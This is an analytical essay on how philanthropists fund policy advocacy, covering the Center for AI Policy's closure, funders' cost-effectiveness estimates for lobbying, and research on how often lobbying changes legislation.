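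The pace didn't last either, and Brian and Hilton had warned in 2021 that the results might partly be luck. The only success on Hilton's list after that June was a cross-party group in the Ukrainian parliament. The British group lost its official registration in March 2024, when its only remaining employee had a family emergency, and restarted in late 2025.

Outsiders mostly liked the group. Brian and Hilton quoted a reviewer from the effective altruism movement who thought it very inexpensive and would have made it their first choice for expansion. Giving What We Can's *Secretariat to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* reports that Founders Pledge found the group had already had a concrete effect on British policy. Giving What We Can later stopped recommending the group, but only because it had decided to rely on fewer evaluators.

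The group had spent much of its time on a bill to make British governments consider future generations. A commenter on the 2021 report asked what the bill would do in practice and whether similar laws had ever made a difference. The reply listed the bill's provisions, which answered only part of the question. Hilton now thinks more work on specific risks might have achieved more.

The group is still good evidence that policy work for the distant future can sometimes change things. It is weaker evidence that a typical group would do as well, because Hilton judged the results and funders had reason to remember a group that did unusually well. Despite the group's results, Hilton failed to raise enough money to expand it in early 2021 and went down to working on it one day a week.

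### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and to create an office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, accepted that Congress might do nothing for years. The center planned to make the proposal familiar so that it would be ready if a disaster or a mass movement suddenly made legislators want one. Green-Lowe thought campaigners had missed such a chance in spring 2023, when legislators were alarmed about AI but nobody had a concrete bill to offer them.

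A policy group can be worth having even if it achieves nothing in most years, just as a town needs a fire station in years without fires. Unfortunately, this also makes it hard to tell a good group from a useless one before it is needed.

In just under two years, the Center had 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to accept changes to their bills. None of those bills passed, although Congress passed very little at the time. The Center also published a complete draft law of its own. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knew how much impact the work had. Meetings are particularly weak evidence, and Hilton's 2025 review criticised policy groups for reporting them as impact.

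The Center raised money easily at first. In 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Center needed $1.6 million a year for its ten staff, and by May it had about $150,000 left. It closed soon afterwards.

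### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe argued that the closure was part of a wider problem. Using staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, Green-Lowe counted about 203 full-time researchers on American AI governance but only 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count involved snap judgements about people's jobs and left out the Center's own staff, and Green-Lowe kept the list of names private. Some researchers also brief officials, but after allowing for this, Green-Lowe still found almost three researchers per advocate.

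Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but five surveyors can't do much for one carpenter. The comparison is a little unfair to researchers, because a survey helps with only one site, while advocates in every country can use the same paper on how to audit an AI system. So the ratio of researchers to advocates isn't enough to decide whether the next grant should go to an advocate.

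That depends more on whether there are good proposals that need someone to promote them. Green-Lowe thought there were about a dozen, while Bergal had thought in 2022 that AI policy had few. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act is better evidence for Green-Lowe's view than the ratio is. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. It was cheap and fairly uncontroversial, yet the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it.

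The former employee was fairly confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of the money for AI safety, and somebody who knew the field well guessed 2.5%. Tax law explains part of the imbalance. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby freely, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. Many foundations can't give to such groups.

### Why funders said no

Green-Lowe also complained that funders used no formal written criteria. Green-Lowe had previously helped run competitions for homelessness grants, where an applicant could earn, for example, up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Green-Lowe wanted AI funders to publish similar scoring rules, partly because most of their staff came from research and might favour researchers without noticing.

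The complaint was somewhat overstated, since Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them as a whole. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 but didn't set out what earned a point. One of them told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and Green-Lowe replied with examples of foundations that did. With published rules, the Center would have known what funders expected, but the funders might not have made better decisions. If they had given points for meetings, for example, the Center would have earned them whether or not the meetings changed anything.

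Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in a letter that Green-Lowe published. It praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It said the Center's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, but not good enough to meet the especially high bar it set for 501(c)(4) groups. It also said several other groups were doing great work and there weren't enough donors for all of them. Longview likewise said its donors couldn't fund all the promising options it had.

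The former employee came to think that the Center's own mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early, including Thomas Larsen, who left within a year after finding political change harder than expected. Green-Lowe believed funders read far too much into Larsen's departure.

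Some commenters suspected other motives. One pointed out that hostile press coverage had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. Another noted that many big funders invest in AI companies, or have close ties to people who do, and might not want to slow those companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center, so such investments don't always deter funders.

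The Center's particular weaknesses probably explain the eight refusals better than a general dislike of advocacy does, because some of the same funders supported its competitors. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with a bigger team, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several advocacy groups. But the refusals weren't all independent. Some funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from others that the Center wasn't a good use of money, so a few people's doubts may have spread widely.

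Green-Lowe also disagreed with one major donor about ambition. The donor said it considered how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should have favoured the Center, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. In principle that's right, since a 0.1% chance of a law worth 1,000 points is as good as a 10% chance of a law worth 10. But nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance by looking at a lobbying record, and at 0.01% the ambitious law would be only a tenth as good a bet as the modest one.

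### Where the money has gone since

Shortly before Republicans took control of Washington in January 2025, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser (who posts as lukeprog) argued that money was not the main constraint on at least one kind of advocacy. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups that could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few groups that seemed good enough. Good Ventures, its main funder, didn't want to fund some of this work, so the team recommended it to other donors. Habryka replied that the team rarely met the people who could do such work well, partly because of its own earlier choices.

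Muehlhauser credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on advanced chips, in addressing the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked on policy for years, mostly behind the scenes. If he is right, public campaigns should be only a small part of what funders pay for, and the most useful work may be the hardest for outsiders to see.

Much more money has since arrived, and Tallinn's priorities now include liability laws, which the Center also wanted. Public First spent enough on the 2026 midterms that the same money would have funded the Center for 39 years.

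But its opponents spent heavily too, so influencing AI policy is no longer as cheap as Karnofsky thought lobbying was in 2013. His argument now fits neglected subjects better, such as Britain's list of national risks or the rules for selling synthetic DNA, where a small group may still be almost the only one lobbying.

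## How funders put numbers on policy influence

Karnofsky's case for lobbying and Habryka's doubts about policy work both depend on how much a campaign changes what a government does. Some funders guess the size of this effect and multiply it by several other guesses to roughly estimate a grant's expected benefit per dollar. This is called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but two people who write down their guesses can see which one they disagree about.

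### The basic calculation

For causes where the benefits come soon, the usual formula is:

> Benefit per dollar = change in the chance of enactment × yearly benefit × years of difference × share carried out ÷ cost

Suppose a charity spends $500,000 campaigning for a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, and the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, from 10% to 15%. If every rider obeyed, the law would save 200 lives a year, but the police enforce it in only half the country. If the law failed, the government would pass a similar one eight years later. The campaign therefore saves 0.05 × 200 × 8 × 0.5 = 40 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Using 15% instead of 5 points would make the campaign look three times as cost-effective as it is.

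For long-term risks, the modeller replaces the yearly benefit with a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. If the reduction is per year, the modeller still multiplies it by the years of difference. A reduction over the law's whole life already includes those years, so multiplying by them again would inflate the answer.

In an invented example, a $2 million campaign adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a law on dangerous viruses passes. If it passes, there is a 50% chance that agencies carry it out, which would cut the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in total. The expected reduction is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 25 in a million, so each one-in-a-million reduction costs $80,000. If the campaign adds only 0.05 percentage points, which the evidence on lobbying doesn't rule out, each one-in-a-million reduction costs $8 million.

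Whether either price is good depends on what else the money could buy. In 2021 Linch asked other members of the movement how much they would pay to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Vasco Grilo collected the answers in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* (2022). For a one-in-a-million reduction, Habryka's answer comes to $10 million, Linch's to about $3 million and the lowest to $1 million. An Open Philanthropy figure comes to $200 million, but its staff had made it deliberately cautious, so their real limit was lower.

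The invented campaign is a bargain by all of these standards at $80,000, but at $8 million Habryka would fund it and Linch would not, even if they agreed on every number in the calculation.

Even $8 million looks like surprisingly good value. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million reduction saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1,000 each. GiveWell's top charities need about $5,000 to save a life, according to Grilo's later post, *Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell’s top charities* (2024). But the result mostly reflects the generous assumption that one law removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the total risk from engineered viruses were 3%, the law would remove a thirtieth of it. If the law removed only 0.001 points, the price of a one-in-a-million reduction would rise another hundredfold, to $800 million.

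### Adding the harm

The formula so far assumes that a failed campaign does no harm. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser gave the example of a grant with a 40% chance of doing good, whose expected value is halved if it also has a 20% chance of doing equally large harm.

Suppose the hypothetical $2 million campaign also has a 2% chance of annoying officials so much that the risk rises by 0.05 percentage points. The expected harm is 10 in a million, which leaves a net risk reduction of 15 in a million, at about $133,000 per one-in-a-million reduction. But if the campaign adds only 0.05 percentage points to the law's chance of passing, its expected benefit is 0.25 in a million and the expected harm is still 10 in a million, so it does more harm than good. A sceptic who thinks that advocates have very little influence but can still offend people should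 therefore not fund them, even if the catastrophe would be enormous.

The law itself may also be harmful. For example, an AI rule could end up helping less careful developers abroad. Muehlhauser calls this sign uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the law's effect would be positive or negative. If the hypothetical law had a 30% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points instead of lowering it by that much, the expected benefit would fall by 60%. Because the law can do damage only if it passes, this loss shrinks when the campaign has less influence, unlike the harm from annoyed officials.

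Muehlhauser found sign uncertainty (doubt about whether a grant will do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research, though he thought some alignment grants had it too. This is a better reason to treat the two kinds of work differently than a general feeling that politics is hopeless.

### A test for lead in paint

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) shows how a large funder fills in the formula. The guide covers the funder's health and wellbeing grants, which have to do roughly 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to an American who earns $50,000 a year. On this scale, a year of healthy life is worth $100,000.

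One grant provided about $350,000 to develop a standard way of testing paint for lead with a handheld X-ray device. A cheap test could help regulators catch more manufacturers who break the rules. Staff gave a best guess and a plausible range for most inputs. The right-hand column uses the pessimistic end of each range.

| Input | Best guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm from lead that comes from paint | 5% | 5% |
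| Chance that the test becomes an official reference method | 50% | 40% |
| Share of the problem in countries that adopt it | 20% | 10% |
| Cut in leaded paint from licensed manufacturers | 20% | 10% |
| Cut in leaded paint from unlicensed manufacturers | 50% | 25% |
| Share of the credit that belongs to whoever develops the test | 10% | 5% |
| Good done per dollar (the bar is about 2,000) | About 6,500 | About 650 |

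The best guesses imply that the test would remove 0.16% of the harm from lead in poorer countries, worth about $3.6 billion a year on Open Philanthropy's scale. Staff credited the developers with a tenth of this, assumed that the grant brought the test forward by eight years, and attributed 80% of the developers' share to Open Philanthropy. The estimated benefit was about $2.3 billion.

Open Philanthropy points out that the grant still meets the bar if any one input is at the pessimistic end of its range. That is reassuring only if the inputs don't tend to be wrong together. If all of them are at the pessimistic end, the grant does about a third of the good needed to meet the bar. This would be very unlikely if the inputs were unrelated, but governments that don't care about lead would be slow both to adopt the test and to punish anyone who failed it.

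The guesses can also change a lot when staff look at them again. Another grant in the guide paid for a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff had assumed the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year, but more than a year later they thought three years was closer. They also lowered the chance of success from 40% to 30%, and thought the drug might take 18 years to reach most patients instead of 8. On balance the grant looked better than before. Staff added the two years because they now thought few others would have paid for the work, but nobody can observe what other funders would have done.

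### The Clean Air Task Force

Climate policy is a useful comparison for long-term risk because its advocates also work for years towards a distant benefit, though they can at least measure emissions. Founders Pledge recommended the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group, in 2018, estimating that a donation would prevent a tonne of carbon dioxide for about $0.29, with a range of $0.03 to $5.50. Clean Air Task Force's *Rated Top Climate Charity by Founders Pledge* gives a narrower range of $0.10 to $1.

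Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of the group's best-known success. In 2018 Congress increased the 45Q tax credit for companies that capture and store carbon dioxide. The group had spent about $4 million on this. The guide assumed a 5% chance that the increase would have come two years later without the group's work, and a 50% chance that the credit would do nothing for carbon capture. These assumptions gave a cost of $1.63 per tonne in the United States, which implies that a credit that worked would save about 49 million tonnes a year.

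They then estimated the credit's effect outside America. They assumed that each doubling of carbon capture would cut its cost by 10%, since technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. The credit could then halve the cost by 2030 and lead other countries to build more, which lowered the estimate for the project to about $0.11 per tonne. They wrote that this estimate was "clearly" wrong, but thought it much more likely to be too cautious than too optimistic. They also guessed that the group's average project was a tenth as effective as this one, which gave about $1 per tonne.

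The calculation used cautious assumptions about how much influence the group had, but not about whether the credit was good for the climate. *Climate recommendations in EA* argues that the credit could keep coal plants running that cheaper wind power would otherwise have replaced. If that is right, a cautious estimate would have to include some chance of higher emissions, but the calculation included none.

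A commenter on Grilo's 2024 post objected that the original 2018 estimate also depended on the group's support for nuclear power and assumed a 0.5%, 1% or 2% chance that new reactors would displace coal. The commenter thought the true figures were far lower and warned against limiting oneself to whole numbers between 1 and 100. That is good advice for any model of policy work, because a guess of 1% sounds modest but can still be a hundred times too high.

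Johannes Ackva, who runs the Founders Pledge climate fund, thought this criticism was far too confident but said the fund no longer relied on the estimate. He had told Grilo that the 2018 analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions". Ackva and colleagues think that nobody can estimate a charity's cost per tonne exactly, but that a funder can still be roughly right about which charities are better.

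Ackva now defends a similar figure with a shorter argument. People can certainly remove a tonne of carbon dioxide directly for $100. Ackva assumes that advocacy does ten times as much per dollar because it influences much larger government budgets. Picking neglected technologies, or young groups that later attract other donors, might multiply the effect by ten again. The result is about $1 per tonne before adjusting for projects that fail or that others would have funded anyway, and Ackva's range is $0.10 to $10.

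Two multipliers of ten are easier to debate than dozens of spreadsheet cells, and Ackva says that research on politics and philanthropy supports the first one. But if each multiplier were really three, the cost would be about $11 per tonne. Founders Pledge's confidence in the group evidently never depended much on the original estimate. It has supported the group every year since 2021, including with $750,000 in March 2025, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Giving Tuesday* (2025).

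### Guessing the change in the chance

The hardest number to estimate is usually how much the funded work changes a policy's chance of being enacted. Stein and Huynh of Giving Green, which advises climate donors, were unusually open about this difficulty in their 2021 model of climate activism. They imagined an ambitious Democratic bill that would prevent 3,200 million tonnes of emissions by 2030 and a modest bipartisan one that would prevent 160 million. In their realistic case, activists raised the ambitious bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points and the modest bill's by 1, at a cost of $0.15 per tonne. Lowering the 5 points to 0.5 raised the cost to $1.23 per tonne. They chose the 5-point figure after talking to political insiders and called it highly subjective.

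They also included a case in which activists made the modest bill 5 percentage points less likely to pass by turning climate change into a partisan issue. In that case, each $1.04 donated would add a tonne of carbon dioxide to the air. The model's result is a cost of −$1.04 per tonne, which is a confusing way to describe harm. A project with a cost of −$100 per tonne would add only a hundredth of a tonne per dollar, yet it looks far worse. Reporting tonnes per dollar would avoid the problem.

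Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, estimated that a campaign could raise the chance of a change in American policy from 10% to 17.5%. When a commenter challenged this, Hilton, who worked there, called the 7.5-point increase guesswork but defended it by citing success rates of 48% in 84 case studies of road safety policy and 47% in 62 studies of adding nutrients to food. Hilton had scaled these rates down, and also cited a charity campaigning against lead paint that had changed a government's policy within six months.

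The case studies are weaker support than they look. The 48% success rate measures how often policies passed, and some of those policies would have passed without a campaign. Researchers may also prefer to write about campaigns that worked.

Hilton argues more convincingly that the starting chance matters, because moving a policy from 15% to 40% is about as easy as moving it from 1% to 5%. Hilton therefore advises advocates to look for measures that might happen anyway and only need a nudge. This makes sense if a campaign multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Going from 10% to 17.5% nearly doubles the odds. The same multiplier would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points instead of 7.5. A funder who expects the same 7.5-point gain for a radical AI law with a 1% chance would therefore overestimate the campaign's effect about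 eightfold.

Michael Dickens tried to start from measurements instead. His 2025 model of letters and calls to legislators used two experiments in American states, each on a single bill. The model multiplies how much each message changes a legislator's vote by the number of legislators and by how often a small shift in votes changes the result. To estimate the cost for Congress, Dickens scaled the state cost up by population, then doubled it because members of Congress probably hear from more people. He estimated that changing the outcome of one bill would cost about $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress. Most of this is the value of the volunteers' time.

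The model covers campaigns of ordinary size, so these prices don't mean that somebody with $58 million can buy a law. About 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. The invented $2 million campaign works out at $40 million per law if it raises the chance of passage by 5 percentage points, which agrees fairly well with Dickens. If it raises the chance by only 0.05 points, the figure is $4 billion per law.

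Dickens estimated that passing a federal version of recent state AI laws would be worth $58 million. He thought that if it cost $30 million, it would be a better use of money than more alignment research, but he had no estimate for alignment research and relied on intuition for that side of the comparison.

Matt Lerner, who later became research director at Founders Pledge, modelled lobbying in Congress after reviewing the academic literature. His model assumed a campaign would cost between $20,000 and $10 million and raise a policy's chance of passing by 0 to 5 percentage points. The policy could add from one to 100 million years of healthy life, with a 10% chance that it did harm instead. The middle estimate was $879 per healthy year, which is quite promising. But the 95% range excluded almost nothing, running from minus $157,632 to almost $28 million.

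| Model | What the campaign adds to the chance of success | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ackva and colleagues, carbon capture credit | 5 points, for a change two years earlier | A deliberately low guess |
| Stein and Huynh, climate activism | 5 points for an ambitious bill, 1 for a modest one | Research and interviews with insiders |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, American policy | 7.5 points | Case studies, experience and guesswork |
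| Lerner, lobbying Congress | 0 to 5 points | Judgement after reading the research |
| Dickens, messages to Congress | 1 point per 19,000 messages | Two state experiments, scaled up |

Most of these figures are between 1 and 8 points, but they are not independent. The modellers read each other's work, and Hilton cited Lerner's estimate as consistent with the 7.5 points. Many people would also choose a percentage between 1 and 10 for something that seems unlikely but possible. Only Dickens began with an experiment, and extending its result from a state legislature to Congress was still a guess.

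### Inputs that depend on each other

Ackva objected that Lerner modeled cost and success as unrelated, so that a $10 million campaign was no more likely to succeed than a $20,000 one. In reality, advocates spend more where they think money will help. Ackva also thought a single general model was a mistake, because defending an existing law is very different from promoting a new idea or using a sudden opportunity such as a stimulus bill.

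Lerner agreed that separate models would be better, but thought that linking cost and success would widen the range of answers. Ackva thought it would narrow the range, and was right about the range for cost per success. If cost and success are unrelated, the computer will sometimes combine a huge budget with a tiny effect, or a tiny budget with a large one, and these combinations produce many of the most extreme answers. Such combinations become rare if bigger budgets usually buy bigger effects.

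For long-term risks, the more dangerous mistake is to ignore the link between a law's strength and its chance of passing. Suppose half of all campaigns push a strong bill that would cut the risk by 0.19 percentage points, but raise its chance of passing by only 1 point. The other half push a weak bill that would cut the risk by only 0.01 points, but raise its chance of passing by 9 points. On average, campaigns raise the chance of passing by 5 points and the bills would cut the risk by 0.1 points, as in the invented $2 million campaign. Using these averages gives the same 25 in a million as before. Calculating each kind of campaign separately and then averaging the results gives only 7 in a million, so each one-in-a-million cut in risk costs $286,000 instead of $80,000. A modeller who pictures a strong law when guessing the benefit, and a weak one when guessing the chance of passing, makes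 this mistake without noticing.

### Claiming the credit twice

Suppose two charities each spend $1 million on a law that would not have passed without both of them. Each can truthfully say that its work was necessary, and each may then report that it won a law for $1 million, even though the law cost $2 million in total. A funder that believes both reports will expect $10 million to win ten laws, when it will win only five.

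Open Philanthropy avoids overstating the return in the tuberculosis example by counting everyone's costs. Its grant was $320,000, but getting the drug to patients would cost about $7 million in all. Dividing by the full cost gave a return of about 3,000 times, while dividing by the grant alone would have given more than 67,000 times.

Its other method is to divide the credit among the groups involved. One group in the guide persuades companies to treat chickens better. Staff gave it 80% of the credit for successes in its own country, because another organisation had helped, and 10% for global agreements, because it had run about a tenth of the campaigns. Such shares should add up to 100%, but different funders don't have to agree on them. Open Philanthropy describes crediting specific groups as a highly uncertain judgement call.

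A funder can also subtract too much when estimating its impact. A modeller who assumes that a law would have come two years later anyway has already subtracted most of the law's benefit. Crediting a partner with half of the remaining two years makes sense only if the modeller leaves out the partner's spending. Otherwise the modeller counts the partner twice, as a cost and as a share of the credit.

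### When one unlikely outcome decides the result

Ackva told Grilo in 2022 that the climate fund probably removed a tonne for between $0.0001 and $10. Grilo fitted a curve to this range and drew ten million random values from it. The median was about 32 tonnes per dollar, but the mean was 2,340. Nearly three-quarters of that mean comes from the highest 1% of values. If the low end of the cost range had been $0.10 instead of $0.0001, the mean would have been about 2 tonnes per dollar.

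One guess about the best imaginable outcome changes the answer more than a thousandfold, and funders can hardly ever correct that guess from experience. A fund could make fifty grants without seeing any case from the luckiest 1%, and its managers would still not know whether such cases exist. Grilo thought the average was too high, partly because it was 7,000 times better than the usual figure for planting forests.

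Dickens noticed the same effect in the model of letters to legislators. A modeller who becomes less sure should widen the range of estimates, but a wider range often raises the average, so greater uncertainty can make a project look better. Dickens called this perverse, but thought that the average was still the right number in principle and that using the median instead was probably the wrong fix. For work on extinction, the median is of little use anyway, because a typical campaign changes nothing.

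A better check is to remove the luckiest 1% of cases and see whether the grant still looks worthwhile. If it doesn't, the funder is betting on those cases and should be able to describe what would happen in one of them.

### Why some funders rely on judgement

Even in health and wellbeing, Open Philanthropy doesn't let a calculation alone decide a grant. For AI and biosecurity, it relied even less on calculation. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky explained how it set a new standard for grants after its funds shrank. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants of the past 18 months by comparing them in pairs and choosing which they would make if they could make only one. They used rough estimates of impact where they had them, and intuition otherwise. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the grants into tiers. Open Philanthropy would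 fund future grants in the top four tiers and some in the fifth. About 40% of the money from those 18 months had gone to the top four tiers, and about 70% to the top five.

Karnofsky agreed that estimating the value of each dollar would be better in theory, but he had tried it and seen others try, and had never believed or understood the results well enough to let them overrule his informal judgement. Doing it properly would also have taken time that he preferred to spend on finding and checking grants. Lerner spent about 100 hours on the review of lobbying, and its model still left most possibilities open. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund used rough calculations for whole types of grant, such as those to independent researchers, and rules of thumb for individual applications.

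The lack of time has become worse. In 2026 *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* said that Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building the field, up from $351 million in 2025. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. One $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI teams is expected to give away more than $30 million in their first year.

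Policy grants go through a similar process. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin, who works on American AI policy, described looking for the one piece of evidence most likely to change his mind. For a weak-looking proposal in an unfamiliar field, this might be a fifteen-minute call with an expert. A colleague in biosecurity tested an applicant's assumptions, asked others about its track record and considered what could go wrong. Open Philanthropy also asked whether the person in charge was an effective leader it was happy to bet on. A funder may well learn more from a call than from a spreadsheet about whether a campaigner can work with Republicans.

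A funder who ranks a policy campaign above a laboratory has to estimate how much the campaign changes. If the funder keeps that estimate private, nobody else can point out that it's a hundred times too high. Applicants also have to guess what their projects must achieve. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Hilton said that Charity Entrepreneurship found this much easier to tell for a global health project than for a biosecurity one, and was therefore more hesitant to start charities that would need Open Philanthropy's long-term money.

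A funder without time for a full model can start with the most they would pay for a given reduction in risk and work out how much influence a campaign would need. At Habryka's limit of $10 million for a one-in-a-million reduction, the invented $2 million campaign would have to add at least 0.04 percentage points to the law's chance of passing. At Linch's limit, it would have to add about 0.13. An experienced lobbyist may have a fairly good idea whether a campaign would add more than 0.13 points, even though nobody can say whether it would add 2 points or 5.

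## How often advocacy changes policy

If charities campaign for ten laws and four pass, but three of those would have passed anyway, the success rate is 40% and the campaigns added only 10 percentage points. A funder needs to know how much the campaigns added, but most research on lobbying measures only the success rate.

### How often policies change

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) measured how often lobbyists achieve any of their goals. They sampled organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the most active the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each what issue they had worked on most recently. This produced a more typical set of issues than earlier research, which had often studied well-publicised political fights. The 98 issues, identified between 1999 and 2002, ranged from trade relations with China to what Medicaid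 pays for social workers' services in nursing homes. The researchers followed them for about four years.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60% of the campaigns they studied failed to change policy. The remaining 40% is a poor estimate of a small charity's chance of getting a bill passed, because the sample favoured issues that many organisations cared about and about 40% of the 2,221 advocates were government officials. A charity without allies in government starts from a worse position.

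Success rates also depend on whether researchers count individual proposals or whole bills. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008. Only 45 became law, and more than 70% never reached the floor of either chamber. Whole bills passed at an even lower rate, because Congress often moves a proposal from one bill to another. For example, a solar tax credit extension failed in an energy bill but passed in the 2008 bank bailout.

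| What the researchers counted | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Lobbying campaigns in Washington, followed for about four years | About 40% |
| Energy proposals in Congress, 2007–2008 | 8.4% |
| All bills and joint resolutions in the same Congress | 4.1% |
| Bills containing the energy proposals | 1.1% |

The reference class can matter even more than the unit. Animal Ask, which studies campaign strategy for the animal movement, looked at animal protection bills in Australia's federal parliament and one state parliament. Every government bill had passed, and every bill from other members had failed. The average pass rate would be useless to a charity that already knows who will introduce its bill.

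Animal Ask also searched for published success rates and found 14 observational studies, mostly from the United States and Europe. Their estimates clustered close to 50%. Animal Ask tentatively suggests that this is because most issues have a winner and a loser. If one group campaigns for a sugar tax and another against it, exactly one of them will succeed, so the success rate is 50% even if neither group influenced anybody.

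### Why existing policy usually survives

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending an existing policy was one of the best predictors of a group's success. Officials have time for only a few of the changes people ask for. They also tend to give more weight to a change's possible drawbacks than to its possible benefits, so an opponent can often win just by raising doubts.

A bill has to survive several votes and approvals, while its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill must pass six stages and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is about 26%. Supporters who raise the chance at one stage to 90% increase the overall chance by about 3 percentage points, while opponents who cut it to 40% at one stage reduce the overall chance by about 13.

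Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. But on most issues neither side had much more money than the other, and where one side did, it tended to win. Rich groups may also have shaped existing laws in earlier fights, and now only have to defend them.

When policy did change, it tended to change a lot. The Cato Institute's review of the book gives the example of sulphur in petrol. The American limit hardly changed for many years, until the Environmental Protection Agency under President Clinton cut it by 90%. Many small refineries in the West went bankrupt because they needed new equipment. Such jumps probably happen because officials ignore most subjects most of the time. Pressure for change builds up, and when officials turn to a subject, they make years of adjustments at once.

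This pattern somewhat supports Green-Lowe's plan of keeping an AI bill ready for a moment of alarm. But a funder can't tell from it whether having a group ready makes a better law more likely, or whether officials would have found a similar proposal elsewhere.

### What energy lobbying added

Kang also estimated how much lobbying changed the chances of the energy proposals. The raw figures make it look powerful.

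| Who lobbied on the proposal | Number of proposals | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0% |
| Only supporters | 225 | 8.4% |
| Only opponents | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

A proposal's chance of passing is more than 8 percentage points higher when lobbyists support it, but it is also more than 4 points higher when lobbyists oppose it. It makes no sense that opposition would help a proposal pass, so the better explanation is that lobbyists on both sides concentrate on proposals that might pass.

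To separate the two effects, Kang modelled four groups of companies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy), each of which decides whether to lobby on a proposal and how much to spend. In the model, the chance that the proposal becomes law is:

> p = (π + F) ÷ (1 + F + A)

Here π is the chance without any lobbying, F is the strength of the lobbying for the proposal, and A is the strength of the lobbying against it. Kang estimates that doubling a group's spending increases its lobbying strength by only about 22%. Companies don't report what they spend on each proposal, so Kang inferred it by assuming that each group spends until another dollar would bring it only a dollar of expected benefit.

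Lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points on average (95% range 0.02 to 0.4), which means it changed the outcome of roughly one proposal in 2,000.

Lobbying was still profitable because the proposals were worth so much to the companies. The average proposal was worth about $802 million to the coal group, so a change of 0.05 percentage points in its chance of enactment was worth about $400,000. The group spent about $290,000 on each proposal it lobbied on. Kang (2015) noted in a shorter account, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, that the major oil companies spent $160 million on lobbying over the two years, when the policies at stake were worth more than $400 billion to them.

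Those profits should reassure a philanthropist only if a law is known to be worth as much to the public. According to the model, a lone supporter who spends $3 million on a proposal that would otherwise have no chance adds only 0.05 points. The hypothetical $2 million campaign for a law on dangerous viruses would add about 0.04 points. That barely meets Habryka's limit on the cost of reducing risk, and is only a third of what Linch's limit would require.

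In the same model, a lone opponent who spends $3 million takes 1.2 percentage points off the chances of a proposal that would otherwise be certain to pass. That is more than twenty times the supporter's effect, but the estimate's 95% range includes zero, and the gap may disappear if the formula changes. There is separate evidence that opponents have an advantage, though. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the 2009 American climate bill was significantly more effective when done by companies that expected to lose money.

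Kang's estimate may be too low. If companies underspend because they hope others will pay, each dollar of lobbying could achieve more than the model assumes. The model also predicts that about 5% of the proposals nobody lobbied on would become law, but none of the 78 did. If each had a 5.4% chance, all 78 would fail only about 1% of the time. Either lobbying matters more than Kang found, or lobbyists are better at avoiding hopeless proposals than the model assumes.

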